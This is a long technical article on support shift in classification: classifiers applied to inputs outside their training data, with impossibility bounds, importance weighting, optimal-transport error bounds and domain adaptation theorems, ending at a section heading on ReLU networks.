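# Support shift in supervised learning: classifiers on inputs their training data never covered

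## What support shift is and how it differs from other shifts

In supervised classification, an algorithm learns from training examples that each pair an input x (such as a photograph, an email or a set of blood readings) with a label y from a fixed list of classes. The algorithm looks for a classifier f that makes few mistakes on these examples, and people then apply f to unlabeled inputs. Support shift occurs when some of these later inputs come from a region where the source of the training examples never produces inputs. The classifier still labels them, because f assigns a label to every possible input.

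Stating this exactly takes two probability distributions over pairs (x, y). Training examples are independent draws from the training distribution, with density p(x, y). The inputs met in use, together with their true labels, are draws from the deployment distribution, with density q(x, y). Many papers call the two source and target. A density is probability per unit of volume, so integrating it over a region gives the probability of that region. What a user cares about is the risk, the average loss of f in deployment:

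R(f) = Σ_y ∫ ℓ(f(x), y) q(x, y) dx

Here ℓ is the loss for predicting f(x) when the true label is y. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the probability of misclassification. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses this form. Training can only minimise the average loss over draws from p, which is not a problem while p and q are the same.

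### Two definitions of support

The support of a distribution is roughly the set of values it can produce. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the set of pairs with positive density, {(x, y) : p(x, y) > 0}. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses the topological definition, in which a point belongs to the support if every open neighbourhood of it has positive probability. This definition does not require the distribution to have a density.

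For most purposes, the two definitions of support agree. For the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the topological support includes both end points, while the positive-density set may leave them out, depending on how the density is written. Such differences have zero probability, and Fang and colleagues treat two supports as different only if the difference has non-zero probability.

The topological definition misses one situation. Suppose training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and every deployment input is exactly 0.5. The point 0.5 lies inside the training support, yet the training distribution gave that exact value probability zero. Absolute continuity rules this out by requiring that any event with probability zero in training also have probability zero in deployment. Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, treats it as a fundamental assumption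 for studying shifts in which some part of the distribution stays fixed. When p and q are ordinary densities, absolute continuity means that q places no probability where p is zero. The topological definition is probably adequate in practice, since a classifier with many training examples near 0.5 has no difficulty at 0.5.

A more important difference is whether the support is a set of inputs, as in Chen and Xia, or a set of input-label pairs, as in Fang and colleagues. The pair version is stricter because an old input with a new label counts as a new pair. But Fang and colleagues look only at inputs when they divide up real data, reasoning that the support of pairs very rarely changes unless the support of inputs changes too.

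### Four ways for two supports to relate

Fang and colleagues list four possible relations between the training support and the deployment support, which are simplest to show with intervals on a line. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) uses such intervals, drawing the coefficients of the training functions uniformly between −1 and 1 and the test coefficients from other intervals. The table keeps that training interval and varies the deployment interval. The missing region is the part of the deployment support that lies outside the training support.

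| Relation of the supports | Deployment inputs uniform on | Deployment probability in the missing region | Support shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −1 to 1 | 0 | No |
| Training wider | 0 to 1 | 0 | No |
| Deployment wider | −2 to 2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Partial overlap | 0 to 2 | 1/2 | Yes |

Distributions with equal supports can still differ. The deployment density could be high near 1 and almost zero near −1, and the first row would still apply. If deployment inputs instead lie between 1 and 2, they share only a single point with the training interval, so all of the deployment probability is in the missing region. The four relations do not include fully separate supports, which are best thought of as the limiting case of partial overlap.

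Benchmarks for support shift usually leave whole categories of image out of training. In one task from Fang and colleagues, a classifier trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 3 must tell odd digits from even ones. Deploying it on all ten digits makes the deployment support wider than the training support, and deploying it on 2 to 9 makes the two overlap partially. If digits are equally frequent, 60% of deployment inputs fall outside the training support in the wider case and 75% in the overlapping one. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the same odd-even task with 0 to 5 in training and 4 to 9 in deployment, so only the 4s and 5s appear in both. These tasks all assume that images of different digits occupy separate regions of image space, which is nearly true, although some badly written digits resemble others.

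### Covariate, class-prior and concept shift

A joint distribution can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y). The usual taxonomy classifies shifts by which factor stays fixed, without considering support.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not: q(x) ≠ p(x) and q(y | x) = p(y | x). Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with lung cancer. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but a person with given smoking habits has the same risk as before.

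In class-prior shift, or label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same: q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x | y) = p(x | y). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which show the disease. By January the detector flags 5% of patients. During an outbreak, pneumonia becomes more common but looks the same on an X-ray.

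Concept shift is a change in p(y | x). For example, a lender that tightens its definition of default will attach different labels to identical borrowers. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the name for cases where p(x) does not change, and they considered simultaneous changes in both factors too hard for anyone to solve yet. They also limit covariate shift to problems where the inputs cause the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and class-prior shift to problems where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Fang and colleagues define the shifts without these causal conditions, and the equations alone are enough for studying support.

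### How support shift cuts across the taxonomy

Support shift looks like an extreme form of covariate shift, in which part of the input distribution moves outside the training support while the labelling rule stays the same. However, the training distribution determines p(y | x) only up to sets of inputs with training probability zero, and the region outside its support is such a set. Chen and Xia conclude that the usual measure of concept shift, the difference between the two labelling rules averaged over deployment inputs, can take arbitrary values once the deployment support extends past the training support. Tasche notes that if the two distributions do not overlap at all, his condition that certain conditional probabilities stay fixed holds trivially.

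Describing a support shift as covariate shift therefore means assuming, without evidence from the data, that the same labelling rule applies in both regions. This is uncontroversial for cats photographed at night, but applying a diagnostic rule for adults to infants needs a justification that training data on adults cannot provide.

Class-prior shift, by contrast, cannot create a missing region as long as every deployment class occurs in training. To prove this, let x be any input with q(x) > 0. Since q(x) = Σ_y q(y) q(x | y), some class y has both q(y) > 0 and q(x | y) > 0. Under class-prior shift, p(x | y) equals q(x | y), so it is also positive. If the class occurs in training, p(y) > 0, and therefore p(x) ≥ p(y) p(x | y) > 0, so x is in the training support. The support of the inputs is the union of the supports of the classes that occur, and changing the proportions of those classes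 adds nothing to it. If a class disappears in deployment, the training support can be wider than the deployment support. Lipton and colleagues explicitly assume the needed condition in their method, that p(y) > 0 for every class with q(y) > 0.

When deployment introduces a class absent from training, the support of the input-label pairs always grows, because no training pair carried the new label. The support of the inputs may not. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on X-rays of healthy and pneumonic lungs, and the classifier then encounters tuberculosis. Some of the new images will look unlike anything in the training set, while others will resemble pneumonia and fall where training density was high. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) distinguishes these cases because checking whether an input falls within the observed range of the features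 may catch the unfamiliar-looking images but gives no assurance about new classes that stay inside that range.

Training data can also miss a region of the input space when every label is present, most likely because a subclass is missing. Fang and colleagues train on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images whose 100 classes fall into 20 superclasses of five. The task is to name the superclass, and training includes only two of the five classes in each. All 20 labels occur in training, but the images under each label differ between training and testing, so this is not class-prior shift. If the data is labeled with the 100 fine classes instead, the same change is a shift in class frequencies, 60 of which were zero in training, so the type of shift depends on how finely the data is labeled.

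Concept shift can occur without new inputs. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* includes a construction, separate from its support shift, in which the digits 0 and 2 swap labels with 1 and 3 in the training data. The images are the same, so the input support has not changed. Under the definition based on input-label pairs, however, the support has changed, because the training data never contained the pair "a drawing of 0, labelled negative". This is a good reason to define the missing region by inputs and treat contradictory labels as a separate problem.

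### Cats and dogs by day and by night

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) illustrates support shift with a classifier of cats and dogs that is trained only on daytime photographs and then used on photographs taken at night.

Suppose that 90% of the training photographs are taken in daytime, compared with 50% of the deployment photographs, and that cats and dogs are equally common by day and by night. Day photographs look the same in training and deployment, and so do night photographs. The importance weight of an example is its deployment density divided by its training density, which is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for a day photograph and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for a night photograph. If the classifier mislabels 2% of day photographs and 20% of night photographs, its error rate is 3.8% under the training distribution and 11% in deployment.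 Applying the weights to the training errors gives the deployment rate, since 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% is about 1% and 0.1 × 5 × 20% is 10%.

If all the training photographs instead come from daytime, the day weight becomes 0.5/1 = 0.5, and the night weight would be 0.5/0, which is undefined. The weighted training error is 1%, but the deployment error is 1% plus half the night error, so it could be anywhere from 1% to 51%. No choice of weights on day photographs narrows that range, which is why importance weighting fails under support shift.

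For comparison, a class-prior shift could be added to the same photographs. The lighting would still change, and cats would make up 80% of the deployment photographs instead of 50%, in both kinds of light.

| Photographs | Deployment share | Training share if 90% day | Weight | Training share if all day | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats by day | 40% | 45% | 0.89 | 50% | 0.8 |
| Dogs by day | 10% | 45% | 0.22 | 50% | 0.2 |
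| Cats by night | 40% | 5% | 8 | 0% | none |
| Dogs by night | 10% | 5% | 2 | 0% | none |

The new class mix only multiplies every cat weight by 1.6 and every dog weight by 0.4, so every finite weight stays finite. The empty cells, where the weights are missing, come entirely from the lighting.

The example also shows that class-prior shift and covariate shift can overlap. If a blurred day photograph fits a cat and a dog equally well, the probability that it shows a cat is 50% when the classes are equally frequent and 80% when cats make up 80% of the photographs. Class-prior shift therefore normally changes p(y | x), which means it is not covariate shift. But if every photograph is unmistakable, p(y | x) is 0 or 1 both before and after the class mix changes, so the change meets the definitions of both shifts.

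A shift can be large without being a support shift. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also describe a training set in which 90% of cats appear indoors and 90% of dogs outdoors, followed by a deployment in which the association reverses. If it reverses completely, an outdoor cat has a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, higher than any in the table, and a classifier that relied on the background will do badly. But the training set included every combination of animal and setting, so giving more weight to the rare ones could have corrected the imbalance.

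### Zero density and very low density

A weight of 500 and no weight at all are distinct in theory, but they can be impossible to tell apart from a finite sample. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 photographs, all taken in daytime. If the true share of night photographs were 0.1%, this would still happen 37% of the time, since 0.999 to the power 1,000 is about 0.37. Even with a true share of 0.3%, it would happen about once in twenty tries. The sample is therefore compatible with a night weight of 167, with one of 500, and with none. These three cases look identical to whoever trains the classifier, because in each there are no night photographs to learn from.

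Taken literally, the formal definitions also count too many inputs as inside the support to be of much use. Moreno-Torres and colleagues draw the inputs in their worked examples from Gaussian distributions, which have positive density along the entire line. No shift between two such distributions can be a support shift, even if their means are ten standard deviations apart, a distance at which the density is about 2 × 10⁻²² of its peak. Camera images have the same problem. If sensor noise can change any pixel to any value, every possible image has some tiny positive density, so a night photograph is inside the support of a camera's daytime images.

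Researchers get around this by asking which inputs could plausibly have appeared in the training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift out of support if some deployment input "could not be reasonably sampled" from the training distribution. For variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they train a domain classifier to tell original images from shifted ones, and use it to approximate how likely each shifted image would have been in the original collection. They find natural shifts hard to classify as wholly in or out of support. In a shift from photographs to sketches, for example, some sketches look almost photographic. Fang and colleagues fit a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data, to features from a partly trained network. In both methods, which inputs count as outside the support depends on the researchers' choice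 of features and cut-off.

A test for whether two samples come from the same distribution cannot establish support shift either. Fang and colleagues observe that the test should come out positive whenever the distributions differ in any respect, whether or not their supports differ. *Control+Shift* (2024), by contrast, models distribution shift through supports alone and ignores density. According to the paper, this simplification suits distributions that are close to uniform, which distributions of real-world photographs are not.

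Unseen regions also exist when the distribution has not shifted. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies the Good–Turing estimate, a classical method for judging how much of a population a sample has missed. If n examples are sorted into distinct states, the number of states that occur exactly once, divided by n, estimates the probability that the next example belongs to a state missing from the sample. With 1,000 photographs and 30 states that occur once, the estimate is 3%. These missed states are inside the training support, but the training set has no labelled examples of them, so a classifier faces them much as it faces regions outside the support. More data from the same source will eventually cover the missed states, but it will not cover regions outside the support, such as night scenes when the source contains only daytime photographs.

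The estimate is weak because it depends on how "state" is defined. In 1,533 short recordings from wearable motion sensors, Pal and colleagues found 14 states when they counted by activity alone, 44 when they added the tilt of the sensor, and 78 when they added the intensity of movement. With a still finer division, they report that about 95% of the probability lies in states with fewer than five examples. That figure reflects the fineness of the division at least as much as the coverage of the data, since a fine enough division leaves nearly every state with a single example.

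### Where the term comes from, and the positivity condition

The problem predates the term "support shift". Storkey credits the term "covariate shift" to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira, and "dataset shift" came into wider use with the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. Storkey's chapter in that volume sorts shifts into six groups, none defined by support. It does discuss training data that fall outside the support of the test data, which is the reverse of support shift and harmless. The terminology was already inconsistent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found "concept drift", "changing environments", "contrast mining" and "fracture points" used for much the same idea, and they found incompatible definitions of covariate shift within a single paper.

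Earlier work mostly mentioned support as a caveat. Lipton and colleagues remark that adapting to a new distribution is impossible in general because the two distributions "might not share support", and then make assumptions that avoid this problem. By 2023, Fang and colleagues had studied the problem directly and named it "support shift", a term they use only for changes that come entirely from mismatched supports. When label noise or a class-prior shift is also present, they use "support-distribution shift". Cohen-Wang and colleagues prefer "out-of-support shift", and *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) formally defines "support mismatch". The "support-query shift" of *Bridging Few-Shot Learning and Adaptation* (2021) is unrelated, because "support" there refers to the support set in few-shot learning, the handful of labelled examples that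 a model receives for a new task.

Statisticians have long used the same requirement in causal inference, where it is called positivity, overlap or common support. To estimate a treatment's effect across a whole population, they must learn from the patients who received it and apply the result to those who did not. The treated patients correspond to the training distribution and the whole population to the deployment distribution. Let e(x) be the probability that a patient with characteristics x receives the treatment. Strict overlap, as stated in *How to select predictive models for causal inference?* (2023), requires η < e(x) < 1 − η for some η > 0. By Bayes' rule, the importance weight of a treated patient is the overall treatment rate divided by e(x). This weight is undefined where e(x) = 0. Strict overlap limits its size, so if half the population is treated and η = 0.05, no weight can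 exceed 10.

*A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* gives an example of what can go wrong when the training data don't cover some inputs. A patient's initial state is 0 or 1, and treatment adds 1 to it, but nobody in the observed data receives treatment. The rule "untreated patients keep their initial state, and treated patients end at 0" fits those data perfectly. If everyone is then treated, the rule is wrong for every patient, because it predicts 0 and the true outcomes are 1 and 2.

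This literature makes a distinction similar to the one between zero and very low density. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, separate deterministic from stochastic positivity. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* gives hysterectomy in biological males as a deterministic violation, since the treatment is implausible by nature. A random violation occurs when a group could have received a treatment but, by chance, the data contain no such cases. Telling the two apart requires knowledge of the subject, just as we need to know how someone collected a set of photographs to tell whether it could have included night scenes or lacks them by chance.

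Overlap also becomes harder to satisfy as the number of recorded characteristics grows. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) prove in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that strict overlap limits how far the treated and untreated groups can differ in their average characteristics, and that this limit tightens as the number of characteristics grows. An image classifier takes one number for every pixel and colour channel, many more than a typical clinical study records. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so this count overstates the difficulty, but there is still little reason to assume that two collections of images share a support just because both are large.

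## What training data leave undetermined outside their support

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose that 30% of deployment inputs fall in the missing region and that every input has one correct label, 0 or 1. Let g be a labelling rule that fits the training distribution perfectly, and let g′ be the rule that agrees with g on the training support but gives the opposite label everywhere in the missing region. Consider two worlds, one in which g is the true rule and one in which g′ is.

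Training examples come only from the training support, where the rules agree, so their distribution is the same in both worlds. Unlabelled deployment inputs also have the same distribution, because the worlds differ only in labels. A learning algorithm that receives both kinds of data therefore produces the same classifier in each world, or the same distribution over classifiers if it uses random numbers. Take any input in the missing region. Whichever label the classifier gives it, that label is wrong in exactly one world. Counted as shares of all deployment inputs, the classifier's errors in the missing region add up to 0.3 across the two worlds, so in at least one of them the error is 0.15 or more. For a missing region with deployment probability b, any classifier f satisfies

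R_g(f) + R_g′(f) ≥ b, and so max{R_g(f), R_g′(f)} ≥ b/2

The bound does not depend on the number of training examples, so collecting more does not help. Tossing a coin to choose labels in the missing region contributes b/2 to the expected error in both worlds, so b/2 is also the best possible guarantee. With k classes, the argument needs k worlds whose labels all differ at every missing input, and the bound rises to b(1 − 1/k), or 0.27 for ten digits and b = 0.3.

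In the example of cats and dogs, half the deployment photographs were taken at night. If every night label could be the reverse of what we expect, no training method can guarantee a deployment error below 25%. Ruling out this reversal is reasonable, but it requires knowledge that the daytime labels do not contain. A classifier can avoid the bound if it is allowed to abstain on the night photographs. Otherwise it must label them, and a neural network's choice of labels there depends partly on its initial weights.

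The worst case may also be very unlikely. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, replace it with an average. They put a prior probability on each combination of training distribution, deployment distribution and labelling rule. Even infinite samples reveal the rule only on the training support, so the best strategy is to keep every rule that fits there, weight each by its prior probability, and predict the label with the most weight. If ρ(y | x) is the share of the weight on rules that give x the label y, the lowest achievable average error is

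1 − E_{x∼q} max_y ρ(y | x)

If b = 0.3, there is no uncertainty elsewhere, and the prior gives both labels equal probability at each missing input, this is 0.15 again. If the prior puts 90% on one label at each missing input, it falls to 0.03. The improvement comes entirely from the prior, and Dong and colleagues concede that practitioners often cannot specify a prior precisely.

### Why concept shift has no definite value there

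Chen and Xia prove that the problem also arises when labels are noisy. The conditional probability p(y | x) is defined as any function whose integral over each set of inputs, weighted by the training distribution, equals the probability that a training example falls in that set and has label y. If x₀ lies in the deployment support but not in the training support, then some open neighbourhood U of x₀ has training probability zero and positive deployment probability. Replacing p(y | x) with a constant c throughout U changes none of these integrals, so the new function is an equally valid version of p(y | x). But raising c from 0 to 1 raises the function's average over deployment inputs by the deployment probability of U.

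A missing region with probability 0.3 can change the average by at most 0.3, so Chen and Xia's description of the average as arbitrary is slightly too strong. A change of 0.3 is still far too large for a classifier that should be wrong 2% of the time.

The usual measure of concept shift for two classes averages |p(1 | x) − q(1 | x)| over inputs, so it has the same defect. This matters because error bounds include the measure. A 2019 bound by Zhao and colleagues, which Chen and Xia take as their baseline, limits the deployment error to the training error, plus a distance between the input distributions, plus the smaller of two concept shifts, one averaged over training inputs and the other over deployment inputs. Nobody can estimate the average over deployment inputs, because p(1 | x) can't be sampled in the missing region. The average over training inputs requires q(1 | x) across the whole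 training support, which is available in principle if the deployment support contains the training support. If the two supports only partly overlap, both averages are ill-defined. Chen and Xia could compute the 2019 bound only on synthetic data, where they had written both labelling rules.

### Comparing labels at neighbouring inputs

Their repair is to stop comparing the two labelling rules at the same input. Instead, they pair training inputs with deployment inputs by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. A pairing γ is a joint distribution whose two marginals are the training and deployment input distributions. Chen and Xia choose the pairing that minimises

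∫ d(x, x′) dγ(x, x′) + β H(γ | p ⊗ q)

where d is the distance between training input x and deployment input x′, and the relative entropy H measures how far γ departs from pairing inputs at random. The minimum, S_cov, is their measure of covariate shift. With β = 0 it is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance moved, and several pairings may tie for the lowest cost. Any positive β makes the best pairing unique, which is why they use this "entropic" form.

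Their new concept shift, S_con, is the average distance between the training label distribution at x and the deployment label distribution at x′, over the chosen pairs. Every pair joins a point in the training support to a point in the deployment support, so the comparison never needs a label probability from a region where its own distribution has no data. The resulting bound on the deployment error of a model h is

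R_q(h) ≤ R_p(h) + L_h L′ S_cov + L S_con

The constants are Lipschitz constants: L_h limits how fast the model's output can change with the input, L′ how fast the loss can change with the output, and L how fast the loss can change with the true label. If the loss is the absolute difference between output and label, L and L′ are both 1. With that loss, a model with a training error of 0.02 and L_h = 2 has a deployment error of at most 0.27 when S_cov = 0.1 and S_con = 0.05. A classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 generally has no finite L_h, because its output jumps at the decision boundary, so the bound is more useful for reported probabilities than for final decisions.

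A large S_con can mean that the labelling rule changed, which is what the old concept shift was meant to measure, or only that the inputs moved across the boundary of an unchanged rule. For example, suppose training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, deployment inputs are uniform between 2 and 3, and the label is 1 whenever x exceeds 0.5. Half the training inputs have label 0 and every deployment input has label 1, so any pairing gives S_con = 0.5, even though the rule is the same in both places.

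Chen and Xia's DataShifts algorithm estimates S_cov and S_con from samples. The transport cost between two samples greatly overestimates S_cov in high dimensions, because even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart. With N examples in d dimensions, the excess shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d). DataShifts corrects for this by splitting each sample in half. It takes the average squared distance between training and deployment halves, subtracts the average squared distance between halves of the same sample, and takes the square root. For S_con, it averages the differences between observed labels over the pairs. Noisy labels raise this estimate, because two draws from the same label distribution can differ.

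The convergence proofs require numerical inputs without heavy tails. The proof for S_con also requires bounded labels and label probabilities that change at a limited rate with the input. No single setting of the algorithm has both guarantees, because the proof for S_cov sets β = 0 and the proof for S_con needs β > 0.

DataShifts also needs labelled examples from deployment, so it doesn't contradict the two-worlds argument. Anyone who has those labels can estimate a model's deployment error directly, without a bound. The algorithm adds a breakdown of the possible causes. In a competition to predict enzyme stability, Chen and Xia trained a small network on the 60 enzyme families with the lowest error in a preliminary run and tested it on the other 120. The estimated bounds were mostly just above the measured errors, and S_con was large. They conclude that concept shift caused the competition's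 widespread failures, but S_con could be large either because the families follow different rules or because they occupy different parts of one complicated rule.

The image experiments measured distances between a network's internal features, so h was only the final linear layer and L_h was easy to calculate. The bound tracked the test error well on coloured handwritten digits. On PACS, a set of 9,991 pictures in several artistic styles, it followed the same trend but was much looser.

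### What assumptions buy

Without deployment labels, we can still rule out some possible labelling rules by making assumptions about their form. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) notes that guarantees of consistent adaptation require either overlap between the training and deployment input distributions or a known parametric form for the labelling function. Smoothness is a weaker assumption, and it determines labels only near the training data.

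Suppose the probability of class 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so that it changes by at most 2r over a distance r, and equals 0.9 at some training point. At distance r from that point it is at least 0.9 − 2r, which exceeds 0.5 when r is less than 0.2, so class 1 is the majority label everywhere within 0.2 of the point, including at inputs in the missing region. Labels there may still be noisy: at a distance of 0.1 the probability could be as low as 0.7, in which case predicting class 1 is wrong 30% of the time. Beyond 0.2 either class could be the majority, and from 0.45 onwards this training point no longer restricts the probability.

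The training data cannot show whether the constant of 2 also holds in the missing region. Suppose a classifier learns to predict whether an office will approve an application, and every applicant in its training records was under 18 and was refused. If the office approves everyone aged 18 or over, the probability of approval jumps from 0 to 1 at the eighteenth birthday. The nearest training examples then give the wrong answer for every adult, even one who has just turned 18. The choice of distance also matters, because two photographs of the same cat, one taken by day and one by night, can differ more in their pixels than photographs of a cat and a dog in the same light.

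A parametric form determines predictions much further from the data. In logistic regression with one input, the log-odds of class 1 lie on a straight line, so two exact values determine them everywhere. Suppose a hospital has records of patients with temperatures between 37 and 40 °C, and the log-odds of critical illness are −3 at 37 °C and 0 at 40 °C. The line gives log-odds of 1 at 41 °C, a probability of 73%, which is believable. At 33 °C it gives −7, or about 0.09%. Hypothermia is dangerous, so the true log-odds must start to rise somewhere below 37 °C as temperature falls, but a model can fit every available record perfectly and still miss this rise.

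Restricting the class of possible rules can similarly determine labels outside the training support. The two-worlds argument depends on a pair of rules in the class that agree on the training support and disagree in the missing region, and a small class may contain no such pair. In an example from Dong and colleagues, inputs lie on a circle and the true rule is a straight line through its centre, with opposite labels on its two sides. Training inputs fill one quarter of the circle. Since any point has the opposite label from the point directly across the centre, the training labels also determine every label in the opposite quarter, and the lowest possible error there is 0. When extrapolation relies on a restricted class of rules, distance from the training data is a poor guide to difficulty. An adjacent quarter is closer to the training data, but the line may pass through it at an unknown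 angle. The average error is then at least 0.125, and 0.25 in the hardest case.

If the assumed class is mistaken, the classifier can be wrong on every input in a region the training data don't cover. For example, if the line need not pass through the centre, it might miss the circle altogether, so that every point has label 1. The training quarter would then contain only 1s, and the assumed class would imply label 0 throughout the opposite quarter. The classifier would get every input there wrong despite having zero training error.

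Partial coverage also reduces error. In another of their examples, the label changes from 0 to 1 at an unknown threshold, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and deployment inputs are spread evenly over the same interval. If the training inputs lie only below −1 and above 1, the lowest average error is 0.25. Extending them inwards to −0.5 and 0.5 reduces it to about 0.06, because half the time the training labels show exactly where the threshold is.

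Unlabelled deployment inputs can also help, but only if an assumption connects them to the labels. Dong and colleagues construct a case in which the deployment inputs form a line segment whose midpoint always lies on the decision boundary. The unlabelled inputs locate the boundary, and one training label shows which class lies on each side, so the achievable error is 0 even though the training and deployment supports do not overlap. In most applications, such a link between the inputs' positions and their labels would be hard to justify.

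### Impossibility results for domain adaptation

In unsupervised domain adaptation, a learner has labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three assumptions about this setting:

- Covariate shift.
- A small discrepancy between the input distributions. They compare the probabilities of every set of inputs on which two classifiers in the chosen class disagree.
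- A small joint error, which means that some classifier in the class does well on both distributions.

Earlier work had shown that a classifier's error rates on the training and deployment distributions differ by at most the sum of the discrepancy and the joint error, so when both are small, a classifier that does well on the first distribution also does well on the second. Ben-David and colleagues prove that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition. For any learner and any sample sizes, they construct a labelling rule under which the deployment error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

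One example shows why joint error matters. Training inputs lie at odd multiples of a tiny number between 0 and 1, and deployment inputs lie at even multiples. The classifiers are thresholds, which give label 1 below some point and 0 above it. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and any interval contains almost the same share of odd and even points, so the discrepancy is close to zero. All training labels are 0, but the deployment labels could be all 0 or all 1, and both possibilities satisfy covariate shift because the supports are disjoint. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, makes the same point that matching the input distributions cannot create labels where the training data have none.

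Their other construction allows a small joint error but a large discrepancy. For example, training inputs could be spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, with label 1 up to 0.85, label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95, and label 1 at a fine grid of odd points above 0.95. Deployment inputs occupy only the even points above 0.95. If these all have label 1, a threshold at 1 classifies every deployment input correctly and misclassifies 10% of training inputs. If they all have label 0, a threshold at 0.85 classifies every deployment input correctly and misclassifies 5% of training inputs. A good joint classifier exists in either case, but the learner cannot tell which case holds.

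These results concern worst cases over labelling rules and assume that the learner has no deployment labels. The examples give the missing points zero training density, but Ben-David and colleagues note that a very small training weight would leave the phenomena unchanged, which makes sense for any training set too small to include those points.

They also show that reweighting can fail even when no region is missing from the training data, if the labelling rule changes. Suppose the training labels stay the same, both distributions cover the whole interval above 0.95, and all deployment inputs fall in that interval. Reweighting the training data towards the interval produces a threshold near 1. This threshold is right if the deployment labels are 1, as in training, and wrong almost everywhere if they have changed to 0. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.85, which is wrong in the first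 case and right in the second. The inputs and training labels are identical in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from the available data whether reweighting will help.

Even when the supports match, a learner may need enormous samples. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, assume covariate shift and a class that contains a perfect classifier for deployment. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states their theorem, the class contains only two rules, "always 0" and "always 1", and no importance weight exceeds 2. A single deployment label would settle the matter. Without one, a learner that wants an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ needs a combined sample of at least

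√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X|)

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. If ε + δ = 0.1, a million possible inputs require about 894 examples. Black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, of which there are 2⁷⁸⁴, would require about 10¹¹⁸. The square root is the one from the birthday problem: with smaller samples, the training set and the deployment sample probably have no input in common. The theorem also assumes zero discrepancy, but that adds nothing here. The two rules disagree on every input, and both distributions give the set of all inputs probability 1.

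Real images are far from arbitrary patterns of pixels, so the figure of 10¹¹⁸ mostly shows how much learning depends on structural assumptions. Smoothness is one such assumption, but it helps less as the dimension grows. For labelling rules with Lipschitz constant λ on a d-dimensional cube, the survey gives a lower bound in which (λ + 1)^d replaces |X|. With λ = 2 and ε + δ = 0.1, the bound is about 53,000 examples in 20 dimensions and about 6 × 10²³ in 100 dimensions.

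There are positive results under the same kinds of assumption. The survey reports that nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the closest training example, succeeds under covariate shift and smoothness with

m ≥ (4λ√d / (Cεδ))^(d+1)

training examples and no deployment data. Here C is the smallest ratio of training probability to deployment probability over the sets of inputs considered. For λ = 2, two dimensions, C = 0.5 and ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to about 12 billion, a sufficient number that is probably far more than necessary. Ben-David and Urner also prove that most of a large sample can consist of unlabelled deployment inputs, with the number of training labels falling back to what ordinary learning requires. Both guarantees rely on C being positive. If any of those sets lies entirely in the missing region, C is zero and the nearest-neighbour requirement becomes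 infinite. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) handles this part of the problem by giving deployment inputs outside the training support a term of their own in the error bound, and its algorithm assumes that the term is small.

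## Why a classifier can be confident where it has no data

Outside the training support, a classifier's labels are a by-product of its form and its training procedure, and so is the confidence it reports with them. Most neural classifiers first compute one number per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits f_1(x), ..., f_K(x) into probabilities:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_r exp(f_r(x))

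A classifier's confidence is the largest of its softmax probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the gaps between logits. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the larger logit minus the smaller. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 6 gives 0.9975. Because the probabilities add up to 1, softmax divides all of the probability among the known classes even when the input fits none of them.

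Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log p_y(x) over the training examples (x, y). Where examples are plentiful, if 70% of those near some input have label 1, the loss is lowest when p_1 is about 0.7 there. But the average has no term for inputs outside the training set. Two networks that give the same probabilities for every training example have the same loss, even if one outputs 0.5 throughout a region with no examples and the other outputs 0.999. Cross-entropy also favours wide gaps between logits, because once a network classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its logits lowers the loss further. The resulting steeper function need not flatten out where the examples stop.

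### ReLU networks far along a ray

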